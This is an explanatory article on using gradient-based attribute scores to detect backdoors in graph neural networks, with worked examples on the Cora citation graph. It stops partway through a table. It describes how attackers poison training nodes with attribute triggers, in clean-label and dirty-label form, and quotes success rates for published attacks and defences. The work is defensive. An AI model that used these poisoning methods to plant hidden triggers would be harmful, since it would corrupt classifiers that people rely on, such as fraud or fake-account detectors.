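# Gradient-based attribute importance in graph neural networks and its use in detecting backdoors

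## Graph neural networks, node attributes and backdoors

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Citation records, social networks and payment systems can all be represented as graphs. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and builds a description of each node from the node's own data and that of its neighbours. One of its main uses is node classification, in which some nodes carry a label and the model predicts the labels of the others. A payment company might use this to classify transactions as legal or illegal, and a social network might use it to look for fake accounts.

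Anyone who can alter the training data can try to plant a backdoor in a graph neural network. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present, but behave normally otherwise. In some attacks the trigger is in the node attributes, the numbers that describe a node. The model must then depend on those attributes to predict the attacker's class, so a defender can search for the backdoor by measuring how much each attribute matters to a prediction. One such measure is the gradient of the model's output with respect to an attribute.

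### The Cora graph and message passing

The usual small example is Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers on machine learning. According to the dataset collection NetSet, 5,429 citation links connect the papers, and each paper has a row of 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed dictionary. An entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it doesn't. The graph has 49,216 entries equal to 1, about 18 per paper, so almost 99% of the entries are 0. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes, which are research topics such as "Theory".

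The input consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a citation links papers $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The attribute matrix $X$ has 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns, and row $x_i$ lists the words of paper $i$. Each entry in $X$ is a node attribute, often called a node feature in the literature.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most backdoor experiments still use, the graph convolutional network or GCN. On Cora they gave it the words of every paper but the labels of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all. The model fills in the rest by message passing, the step in which it updates each node by combining it with its neighbours. One layer of message passing computes, for each paper $i$,

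$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that describes paper $i$ at layer $l$, starting with its attributes, $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$. $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one, to include the paper itself. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ is learned in training and is the same for all papers. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

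The layer takes a weighted sum of the rows for the paper and its neighbours, multiplies it by the trained weights and sets negative values to zero. If a paper has three neighbours, then $d_i = 4$ and its own row has weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1/4$ in the sum. A neighbour with eight links has $d_j = 9$, so its row has weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 9} = 1/6$.

Kipf and Welling's full model stacks two such layers:

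$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big),$$

where the matrix $\hat{A}$ collects the weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ and has zeros for pairs of papers with no link. Before the last step each paper has seven raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

Each word in the dictionary has its own row in $W^{(0)}$. Changing a word from 0 to 1 in paper $i$ adds that row, scaled by $1/d_i$, to the paper's own sum, and a similarly scaled copy to the sum of each neighbour. The second layer carries the effect one link further, so an attribute can shift predictions for papers up to two citations away, though it influences its own paper most directly.

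The larger graphs in the literature have the same layout. *DShield*, which Yu, Ma and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, uses four of the graphs below to test the most fully worked-out defence based on attribute scores. CiteSeer comes from an earlier experiment.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Attributes per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
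| CiteSeer (papers) | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed (papers) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| Flickr (images) | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 |
| OGBN-arXiv (papers) | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 |

Yu and colleagues list 1,443 attributes for Cora, ten more than the standard count. They also use a stricter split than Kipf and Welling, who keep the test nodes in the graph during training but without their labels. In Yu and colleagues' split, called inductive, the test nodes are absent until training ends, like people who join a social network after the model is deployed.

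### How a backdoor gets into the model

*Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of the field, divides the attack into three steps: poisoning the data, training the model, and activating the backdoor. On Cora, for example, an attacker might want papers from other classes to be classified as "Theory", the target class. Before training, the attacker adds the trigger to a small number of training papers labelled "Theory", called the poisoned nodes. The model's owner then trains it as usual. Training favours any regularity that helps predict the labels, and the trigger predicts "Theory" very well, so the weights come to link the two. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to a new paper about genetic algorithms, and the model classifies it as "Theory".

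Papers without the trigger get the same answers as before, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. A backdoor differs from an attack at test time, which changes the inputs but not the model (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*).

In many attacks, the trigger is a few new nodes, often three, that the attacker links to the node whose class they want to change. In a social network, these could be fake accounts. Other attacks leave the graph's structure alone and alter some of that node's own attributes. Which form is more realistic depends on who controls the data. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that registering new accounts is easy, whereas editing the stored data of existing users is much harder. This objection to altering attributes is weaker when people supply their own, since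 an attacker can write whatever is needed into their own profile or paper.

Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. A dirty-label attack takes papers from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as "Theory". Anyone who read one of those papers could see that the label was wrong. A clean-label attack poisons only papers that really are about theory, so checking the labels does not reveal it. Zhang, Ma and Dai consider this the realistic case, because in many applications experts working for the data's owner assign the labels and an outsider cannot change them.

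However, clean labels make the attack harder. A genuine theory paper already has words and citations that explain its label, so the model can learn the label with little use of the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai found that attacks built on relabelling lost much of their success without it. A clean-label attack succeeds only if the model gives the trigger a lot of weight despite those words and citations, and a defender who measures attribute importance ought to be able to see that reliance.

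Yu and colleagues tested DShield against two clean-label attacks that alter attributes, GCBA and PerCBA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed GCBA, presented in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, for models that learn descriptions of nodes by comparing altered copies of a graph. Yang, Li and colleagues designed PerCBA, presented in *PerCBA*, for node classification with few labels.

### Measuring an attack

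Two percentages describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test nodes from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If the attacker adds the trigger to 100 test papers, none of them about theory, and the model classifies 90 of them as "Theory", the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test nodes that the model classifies correctly. If it classifies 164 of 200 such papers correctly, clean accuracy is 82%. A good attack has a high success rate and does not change clean accuracy, while a good defence lowers the success rate without reducing clean accuracy much.

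Yu and colleagues held back 20% of each graph for testing. They put the trigger on half of those nodes to measure attack success and left the other half clean to measure accuracy. On Cora, the attacker poisoned only 10 of the several hundred labelled training papers. Without a defence, GCBA reached a success rate of 81.74% and PerCBA 84.87%, while clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%. Both attacks were less successful on the much larger OGBN-arXiv graph, where GCBA reached 26.84% and PerCBA 18.06%.

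A clean model also puts some nodes in the target class by mistake, so a success rate above zero does not prove that a backdoor exists. When Yu and colleagues trained on graphs with no poisoned nodes, they measured rates of about 8 to 9% on Cora. On PubMed, which has only three classes, the rate was between 38% and 40% in four of their five settings. A success rate of 35% after a defence would therefore mean that much of the backdoor had survived on Cora, but on PubMed the defence may have removed all of it.

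### An early attack through attributes

Xu, Xue and Picek showed in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that altering node attributes is enough to plant a backdoor, without adding nodes or edges. They trained on 20% of the nodes in Cora and CiteSeer, altered 10% of the attributes in 15% of those training nodes, and relabelled the altered nodes as the target class, which makes this a dirty-label attack. They used a graph attention network, which is similar to a GCN but learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

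They also tested whether it mattered which attributes the attacker changed. They ranked the attributes with GraphLIME, a tool that picks out those most representative of a model's prediction for a node and its surroundings. They then altered the most representative attributes, the least representative, or a random selection.

| Attributes altered | Success on Cora | Loss of clean accuracy | Success on CiteSeer | Loss of clean accuracy |
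|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.01% | 2.23 points | 96.35% | 1.72 points |
| Most representative | 84.11% | 0.66 points | 95.28% | 1.39 points |
| Least representative | 84.22% | 1.95 points | 96.26% | 1.72 points |

The choice of attributes made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues concluded that an attacker could use the least representative attributes and so be harder to detect, but they ran no detector. Their trigger covered ten per cent of Cora's dictionary, or about 143 words, while the average paper contains 18. Counting the ones in each row would have exposed the poisoned papers.

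Smaller triggers also work. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SPEAR, a newer attribute attack, on Cora. The trigger used about 2% of the attributes, some 29 words, and the attack had a success rate of 97.27%.

The 2021 experiment ranked words using a model trained before the attack. Trigger words that carried little weight in that model must have become important after training on the poisoned graph, or the trigger would have had no effect. Because an attacker can choose attributes that mattered little beforehand, a defender should compute importance on a model trained with the suspect data.

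### What the defender has to work with

Yu and colleagues assume a defender who wants to build a model from a graph supplied by a third party. The defender has full access to the graph's attributes, edges and labels, and may train and analyse any number of models on it. The defender does not know whether the graph contains a trigger, what form a trigger would take, which class it would target or how many nodes would carry it. The defender also has no trusted clean data for comparison. Some earlier defences relied on such data, but Yu and colleagues consider that unrealistic because checking enough nodes by hand is expensive. Pan and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions.

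In this setting, the attacker can see and change part of the training graph but does not know the design or weights of the model the defender will train. The attacker therefore has to develop the trigger on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the defender's model.

A defender in this position might start by checking the edges. Linked nodes in real graphs tend to resemble each other, but a node added by an attacker often looks nothing like the node it is attached to. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a check called Prune, which deletes the 10% of edges whose ends have the least similar attributes. Against GTA, an attack that adds nodes, Prune cut the success rate on OGBN-arXiv from 94.8% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. Dai and colleagues then designed added nodes that resemble their neighbours,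 which weakens the check, but Prune takes little computation and is effective against triggers that lack this resemblance.

Removing edges does not remove an attribute trigger, because the trigger sits in the poisoned paper's own row of $X$ and every edge around that paper is a real citation. When Pan and colleagues applied pruning to SPEAR on Cora, the attack's success rate rose from 97.27% to 99.56%. They also tried RIGBD, a stronger method that drops edges at random and flags the nodes whose predictions change most. The success rate was still 62.28% on Cora and about 90% or more on PubMed, Flickr and OGBN-arXiv. With SPEAR, predictions for poisoned nodes varied no more than those for clean nodes when edges were dropped, so RIGBD had no signal for telling them apart.

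Pruning can even help the attacker, and a possible reason follows from the message-passing formula. Altered attributes make a paper look unlike its neighbours, so the check may delete its genuine citations. If the paper with three neighbours loses two of them, $d_i$ drops from 4 to 2 and the weight on its own altered row rises from 1/4 to 1/2, leaving less unaltered information from neighbours to offset it. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Cora, pruning raised GCBA's success rate from 81.74% to 99.70% and lowered PerCBA's only from 84.87% to 69.01%.

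## Computing attribute scores from gradients

To find an attribute trigger, a defender needs a score for each number in a node's row. The gradient provides one. Let $S$ be an output of the trained model, for example the logit for "Theory" on one Cora paper, and let $x_{uj}$ be attribute $j$ of paper $u$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to that attribute is the change in $S$ per unit of change in $x_{uj}$, for a very small change $\varepsilon$ with everything else held fixed:

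$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{uj}} \approx \frac{S(x_{uj}+\varepsilon)-S(x_{uj})}{\varepsilon}.$$

If raising the entry by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, the gradient is 2. This gradient measures how the output responds to the input while the weights stay fixed, unlike the gradients used in training, which measure how the output responds to the weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers, using the gradient of a class score to map which parts of an image mattered for that class.

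A word is either in a paper or not, so changing its entry by 0.01 doesn't correspond to any real change in the paper. But the model treats the entry as an ordinary number. If the model's output changes linearly as the entry goes from 0 to 1, the gradient equals the effect of adding the word.

A defender could also measure that effect directly by removing one word at a time and rerunning the model. Scoring a Cora row this way takes up to 1,433 extra runs, whereas one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every attribute. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that removal methods can take hours for a single image.

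### The gradient of a two-layer network

For the two-layer graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling, the gradient has a formula short enough to write out. The logit of class $c$ for paper $v$ is

$$z_{vc}=\sum_k \hat{A}_{vk}\sum_m W^{(1)}_{mc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{km}),\qquad p_{km}=\sum_u \hat{A}_{ku}\sum_j x_{uj}W^{(0)}_{jm}.$$

Here $p_{km}$ is the number that enters hidden unit $m$ at paper $k$, before ReLU. Suppose attribute $j$ of paper $u$ rises by a small amount $\delta$. The first layer changes $p_{km}$ by $\hat{A}_{ku}W^{(0)}_{jm}\delta$. ReLU passes this change on if $p_{km}$ is positive and blocks it if $p_{km}$ is negative. The second layer multiplies whatever gets through by $W^{(1)}_{mc}$ and by $\hat{A}_{vk}$. Adding up over all hidden units and all papers in between gives

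$$\frac{\partial z_{vc}}{\partial x_{uj}}=\sum_k \hat{A}_{vk}\hat{A}_{ku}\sum_m \mathbf{1}[p_{km}>0]\;W^{(0)}_{jm}W^{(1)}_{mc}.$$

The gate $\mathbf{1}[p_{km}>0]$ is 1 if the hidden unit is active and 0 if not. Each $k$ stands for a two-step path from $u$ through $k$ to $v$, where a step may stay at the same paper. The two edge weights determine how much of the change a path can carry, and the gates at $k$ determine which products of weights are included in the sum. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of sum for any number of layers.

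The formula gives a paper's own attributes a different weight from those of its neighbours. Let $v$ be the earlier paper with three neighbours, and suppose that each neighbour has eight links. The words of $v$ can reach its logit by staying at $v$ for both steps, with weight $1/4\cdot 1/4=1/16$, or by going to a neighbour and back, with weight $1/6\cdot 1/6=1/36$ for each of the three. These weights add up to about 0.146. The words of one neighbour $u$ can cross the edge in the first step or the second, which gives $1/6\cdot 1/4+1/9\cdot 1/6$, or about 0.060, if the two papers have no neighbour in common. If the same gates are open everywhere, a word in $v$ therefore has about 2.4 times the gradient of the same word in $u$.

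These weights depend on the links around a paper. If $v$ had only one neighbour, and that neighbour had no other links, the weight on $v$'s own words would be $1/4+1/4=0.5$, over three times as much as before. The same word would have a much larger gradient without being any more suspicious. Xu, Li and colleagues studied this effect in general, measuring the influence of one node on another by adding up the absolute values of all the gradients between them. They proved that if every path is equally likely to be active, a node's expected influence is proportional to the chance that a random walk along the edges ends there. The proof is for layers that take a plain average, but a nearly identical result holds for Kipf and Welling's weights. Networks trained on Cora showed patterns close to the prediction.

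Large gradients may thus reflect few links instead of a backdoor. Attackers may also prefer nodes with few links. The default selection method in Yu and colleagues' attacks favours such nodes because poisoning them disturbs the rest of the graph less. Comparing one node's attributes with each other is safer. *BANGS* (2024), a paper on training graph networks with few labels, uses a similar derivation for single attributes and obtains a random-walk factor that doesn't depend on the attribute. On average, then, the links change the scale of a node's scores but not the order of its attributes.

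### A four-attribute example

The choices that follow are easier to see in a smaller network with one layer, two classes ("Theory" and "other") and four attributes: the words "bound", "proof" and "genetic", and a trigger word. The network averages a paper's row of attributes with its neighbours' rows, multiplies each average by that word's weight, and adds the results to get the margin, which is the logit for "Theory" minus the logit for "other". The weights are 0.6, 0.3, −1.2 and 3.0, in the order the words are listed above. The model predicts "Theory" when the margin is positive.

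A one-layer graph convolutional network is cruder than a two-layer one but still realistic. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 70.8% with one layer and 79.8% with two, compared with 53.1% and 55.9% for networks of the same depth that ignore the links.

Paper $v$ is a poisoned paper with the label "Theory", and it has two neighbours, $u$ and $w$:

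| | "bound" | "proof" | "genetic" | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper $v$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour $u$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour $w$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight in the margin | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 3.0 |

The margin is $0.4+0.2-0.8+1.0=0.8$, so the model predicts "Theory". Without the trigger, the margin would be −0.2 and the model would predict "other". Each paper counts for one third of the average, so the gradient of the margin with respect to $v$'s attributes is one third of the weights: (0.2, 0.1, −0.4, 1.0). The trigger has the largest entry, 1.0. This is also exactly how much the margin falls when the trigger is removed, because this network has no ReLU and its output is linear in the attributes.

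### Multiplying by the attribute's value

The word "proof" has a gradient of 0.1 at paper $v$ even though it doesn't occur there, because the gradient describes how the prediction would change if someone added the word. To find how much each attribute contributes to the current prediction, one can multiply its gradient by its value. This score is called gradient times input, and for $v$ it gives (0.2, 0, −0.4, 1.0).

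Ancona and colleagues explain the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a formula for the return on two investments, $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if someone has put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the contributions are $1,050 and $100. The gradient shows where to put the next dollar, while gradient times input shows how much of the return came from each investment. A defender usually wants to know how much each attribute contributes to the current prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) similarly says that methods that divide the prediction among the inputs are suited to auditing which inputs a network relies on, but less suited to finding out how unstable a system is.

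The contributions also sum to the margin, which is 0.8. The four scores at $v$ sum to 0.8. Neighbour $u$ has scores (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0), which sum to 0.3, and neighbour $w$ has scores (0, 0.1, −0.4, 0), which sum to −0.3. The two neighbours' totals cancel, so the prediction is determined by $v$'s own words, mainly the trigger.

The same holds for the two-layer network, even with ReLU. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network is linear in its inputs, and *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the higher-order terms of its series expansion are zero. Kipf and Welling's formula also has no constant terms, so gradient times input, summed over all attributes of all papers, equals the logit exactly. Many software versions add a constant to each unit, and the sum then omits the constants' contribution to the logit.

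A single score can be misleading even when the sum of the scores is exact, because removing an attribute may open or close a gate. Suppose a hidden unit receives −2 from a paper's genuine words and 3 from the trigger. The unit is active with a value of 1, and gradient times input gives the trigger a score of 3. Removing the trigger would close the gate and lower the unit's value by only 1, to 0.

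The opposite case is worse for a defender. Suppose a hidden unit counts in favour of "Genetic Algorithms", and it receives 2 from the genuine words and −3 from the trigger. The total is −1, so the gate is closed and every gradient through this unit is zero, even though the trigger has suppressed evidence worth 2 for the correct class. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, in which two inputs lower a network's output from 0.5 to 0.1 while both have a gradient of zero. A trigger that worked only by closing gates would get a score of zero, though removing it and running the model again would reveal its effect.

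Gradient times input also gives zero to any attribute whose value is zero. If an attacker deletes words, the missing words get no score, however much their absence affects the prediction. The plain gradient still indicates how restoring them would affect the prediction. If an attack may add or delete words, it makes sense to compute both scores.

### Scores for nodes and scores for attributes

Early work on explaining graph networks often reduced the gradient to one number per node. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) tested sensitivity analysis, which takes the squared norm of the gradient (the sum of its squared entries). *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes theirs as the first study to focus on explaining such networks.

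When applied to each node's row, sensitivity analysis combines all the attributes into a single score for the node. In the four-attribute example, paper $v$ scores $0.04+0.01+0.16+1.0=1.21$. One cannot tell from this total that the trigger contributes 1.0, or that "genetic" counts against the label. Neighbours $u$ and $w$ also score 1.21, although neither contains the trigger, because in an averaging network the gradient is the same for all three papers whatever words they contain.

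Baldassarre and Azizpour saw a related problem in an artificial test. They trained a network on graphs of people who were sick or healthy, and immune or not, to predict who would be sick after one step. Sick people infected anyone they were connected to through certain links, unless that person was immune. In one case person 1 infected person 2, but sensitivity analysis gave the most weight to person 2, because making person 2 sicker at the start would make them sicker at the end. This correctly describes how the network behaves, but it doesn't identify person 1 as the cause of the infection.

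Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the prediction itself among the inputs, gave positive scores to person 1's sickness and to the link, and a negative score to person 2's initial health. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of this method equals gradient times input when the network's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. The infection test is therefore also evidence for multiplying the gradient by the input value.

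Baldassarre and Azizpour argue for scoring each attribute separately, since an attribute in a graph, unlike a pixel, often has its own meaning. They also point out that the way a network combines neighbours affects the scores. Summing or averaging sends some gradient back to every neighbour, but taking the maximum sends it only to the neighbour with the largest value, so if two neighbours carry the same trigger, one of them may get no score.

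Importance scores for whole nodes suit attacks that add nodes. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nodes around each poisoned node by importance and counted how many of the top three belonged to the trigger. In four clean-label attacks on Cora, the share was between 12.3% and 42.4%, which they give as the reason those attacks did poorly. An attribute trigger adds no nodes, so the ranking could at most point to the poisoned node itself, which is usually important for its own prediction even without a trigger.

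### Logit, margin, probability or loss

The gradient also depends on which output one differentiates. The logit of the predicted class is the simplest choice, but it can give a high score to an attribute that doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose a common word adds 2 to the logits of all seven Cora classes. Its gradient for the "Theory" logit is 2, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each weight its average over all classes.

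The margin already includes this correction, because anything that adds equally to both logits cancels out. With more than two classes, the defender has to choose which class to compare against. The class with the second-highest logit is a natural choice for explaining why the top class scored higher. A defender who suspects a backdoor with a particular target class might instead use the margin between that class and the one the paper seems to belong to.

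The probability is computed with the softmax function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues show how such flattening affects scores from their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares the output with its value at a reference input. In their example, two inputs can each add 100 to the value passed to a function of this kind. If only one input is present, it gets a score of 0.5. If both are present, each gets 0.25, because they share credit for an output that can't go much higher. When scores are computed before the final function, each input that is present gets 100 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend computing scores before the softmax. This matters for backdoors because a trigger may contain many attributes that have the same effect. In their case studies on Cora, Yu and colleagues set the trigger size to 200 for the attacks that alter attributes.

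The last option is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single paper, the usual cross-entropy loss is $L=-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the paper's label $y$. It is convenient because the training code already computes it. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c-1$ for the label and $p_c$ for every other class. With the chain rule, the gradient with respect to attribute $j$ of paper $v$ becomes

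$$\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x_{vj}}=-(1-p_y)\left(\frac{\partial z_{vy}}{\partial x_{vj}}-\sum_{c\neq y}\frac{p_c}{1-p_y}\,\frac{\partial z_{vc}}{\partial x_{vj}}\right).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the gradient of the margin between the label's logit and a weighted average of the other logits. The loss gradient is this expression multiplied by $-(1-p_y)$. The minus sign reverses the meaning of positive and negative scores, and the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks the scores as the model becomes more confident in the label.

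For paper $v$, a margin of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.690 for "Theory", so the factor is −0.310:

| Score at paper $v$ | "bound" | "proof" | "genetic" | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin gradient | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Probability gradient | 0.043 | 0.021 | −0.086 | 0.214 |
| Loss gradient | −0.062 | −0.031 | 0.124 | −0.310 |

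### The sign of the loss gradient

In the last row of the table, the attributes that support the label have negative scores. Raising the trigger lowers the loss, which means the label becomes more probable. "Genetic" has a positive score because raising it increases the loss.

This makes the published description of DShield ambiguous. Yu and colleagues score each attribute with the gradient of the node's cross-entropy loss. They then form an attribute mask, a row of zeros and ones that later helps to group similar nodes, by writing a 1 wherever the gradient is positive. They describe the remaining attributes as those with positive contributions to the prediction, but a positive loss gradient means the attribute counts against the label. The printed formula gives paper $v$ the mask (0, 0, 1, 0), which keeps "genetic" and drops the trigger.

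One possibility is that the formula contains a mistake, and that the software differentiates a class score or reverses the sign of the loss. The mask would then be (1, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying it by $v$'s attributes gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which keeps only "bound" and the trigger. Yu and colleagues describe the mask in terms of positive contributions more than once, which supports this reading. For their case studies, they also cite Grad-CAM, an image method that uses gradients of a class score.

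On the other reading, the software follows the formula, and DShield groups nodes by the attributes that oppose their labels. The defence's good results don't rule this out, because Cora's rows are so sparse that one with as many as 200 altered entries might stand out under either mask. The sign in the released code, in dshield.py, would show which reading is right. Anyone who writes their own version can test the sign by zeroing an attribute that the mask keeps. The margin should usually fall, and if it usually rises, the sign is wrong.

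Using absolute values avoids the question but hides the difference between evidence for and against a class. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) describes summing absolute values as the usual way to turn gradients into a map of an image. Ancona and colleagues left this kind of map out of their comparison because it hides that difference. In the example, absolute values would rank "genetic" above "bound", although "genetic" is evidence against "Theory". A trigger has to push predictions towards the target class, so the sign is useful to a defender.

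Adding up losses can also give a score the wrong sign. Training code normally computes one loss for all labelled papers. But paper $v$'s words also affect its neighbours' predictions, so the gradient of the total loss mixes $v$'s own score with the effect on its neighbours' losses. Suppose $u$ and $w$ also cite each other. Then all three papers average the same three rows, and all have a margin of 0.8. If $u$ has the label "other", the trigger in $v$ raises $u$'s loss, with a gradient of 0.690. Added to $v$'s own −0.310, this gives 0.380, so the trigger seems to oppose $v$'s label. Yu and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by using only the node's own loss. The simplest way to compute it is one backward run for each labelled node, or 541 runs for their version of Cora.

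### Why a strong trigger can have a small score

Suppose that training has given the trigger a weight of 30 instead of 3. Paper $v$'s margin rises to $0.4+0.2-0.8+10=9.8$, and the model gives "Theory" a probability of 99.994%. The margin gradient for the trigger rises from 1.0 to 10, but the loss gradient shrinks from −0.310 to about −0.00055.

| Trigger's weight | Margin | Probability of "Theory" | Margin gradient | Loss gradient |
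|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 69.0% | 1.0 | −0.310 |
| 30 | 9.8 | 99.994% | 10 | −0.00055 |

This effect is called saturation. The model already gives the label a probability so close to 1 that a small change in any attribute barely affects the loss, but a large change still matters. Removing the stronger trigger would return the margin to −0.2 and raise the loss from almost zero to 0.80, over 1,400 times the increase estimated from the gradient. Probability gradients shrink in the same way.

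Saturation is a serious problem for finding backdoors, because training lowers the loss on poisoned nodes too. The loss gradients on those nodes shrink as the model learns the trigger. By comparison, a clean paper that also has two neighbours, but about which the model is undecided, has a margin of 0 and a label probability of 50%. The word "bound" therefore has a loss gradient of −0.1 on that paper, about 180 times the size of the strong trigger's. A defender who ranked attributes across the whole graph by the size of the loss gradient would put the trigger near the bottom.

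The shrinking matters less within a single row, because the factor $1-p_y$ is the same for all of a node's attributes and cancels out when they are compared. At paper $v$, the trigger accounts for 59% of the total absolute gradient with a weight of 3 and 93% with a weight of 30, whether one uses the margin or the loss. The margin gradient avoids the shrinking, and it can also show whether one node relies on an attribute more heavily than another, after allowing for the difference in their links.

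### What a mask of signs leaves out

DShield's mask avoids saturation in another way, by using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size. It treats a score of −0.00055 the same as one of −0.310 because both are negative. But the sign alone may contain very little information about a particular node.

The clearest case is a two-layer network with two classes and no ReLU. All the gates are then permanently open, and the two weight matrices combine into a single weight $m_j$ for each attribute. The gradient of paper $v$'s margin with respect to its own attribute $j$ is

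$$\frac{\partial M_v}{\partial x_{vj}}=(\hat{A}^2)_{vv}\,m_j,$$

where $(\hat{A}^2)_{vv}$ is the total weight of the paths that start and end at $v$, the 0.146 of the earlier calculation. This number differs from paper to paper but is always positive, because every paper includes itself in the sum. The sign of the gradient is therefore the sign of $m_j$, and it is the same for every paper in the graph, poisoned or clean. The loss gradient adds only the factor $-(1-p_y)$, so its signs are the same for all papers with the same label.

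In the four-attribute example, the mask of supporting attributes is (1, 1, 0, 1) for $v$, $u$ and $w$. Multiplying it by each paper's attributes gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for $v$, (1, 1, 0, 0) for $u$ and (0, 1, 0, 0) for $w$. These rows differ only because the papers contain different words. The model contributes only the mask, a single list of words that support "Theory", and the mask gives "proof", with a weight of 0.3, the same value as the trigger, with a weight of 3.0 or 30.

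In real networks, gradients vary more between nodes. With ReLU, different hidden units are active for different papers, so an attribute may support the label in one paper and oppose it in another. With more than two classes, the weighted average of rival logits in the loss gradient also varies from paper to paper. The signs can therefore carry information about individual nodes, though how much depends on the model. A defender can measure this by comparing the masks of nodes with the same label before multiplying them by the attributes. If the masks are nearly identical, any groups that appear after the multiplication reflect which attributes the nodes share.

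Shared attributes can still be good evidence, since poisoned nodes may carry similar triggers. Yu and colleagues use the term "attribute over-emphasis" for a backdoored model's excessive reliance on altered attributes, and their conference slides describe it as "high similarities of important attributes". A mask can show this similarity, but a defender needs both the size and the sign of the scores to see how heavily the model relies on the attributes. Multiplying the margin gradient by the attribute's value preserves both.

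## Choosing a gradient method and testing its scores

Researchers have proposed several refinements of the plain gradient, mostly for image classifiers, and each addresses a different weakness. Some work poorly on rows of words, so a defender should test the scores before using them to look for a trigger.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017). They illustrate the problem with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

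Their method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all attributes add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise checking the sum and adding points if the error is larger.

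The method fixes the problem with the loss gradient in the four-attribute example. Suppose the trigger in paper $v$ has a weight of 30, and $v$'s row grows from zeros to its actual values while the neighbours stay fixed. The margin rises from 0 to 9.8, and the loss falls from 0.693 to almost 0.

| Score at paper $v$ | "bound" | "genetic" | Trigger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient times input | −0.00001 | 0.00002 | −0.00055 | −0.00054 |
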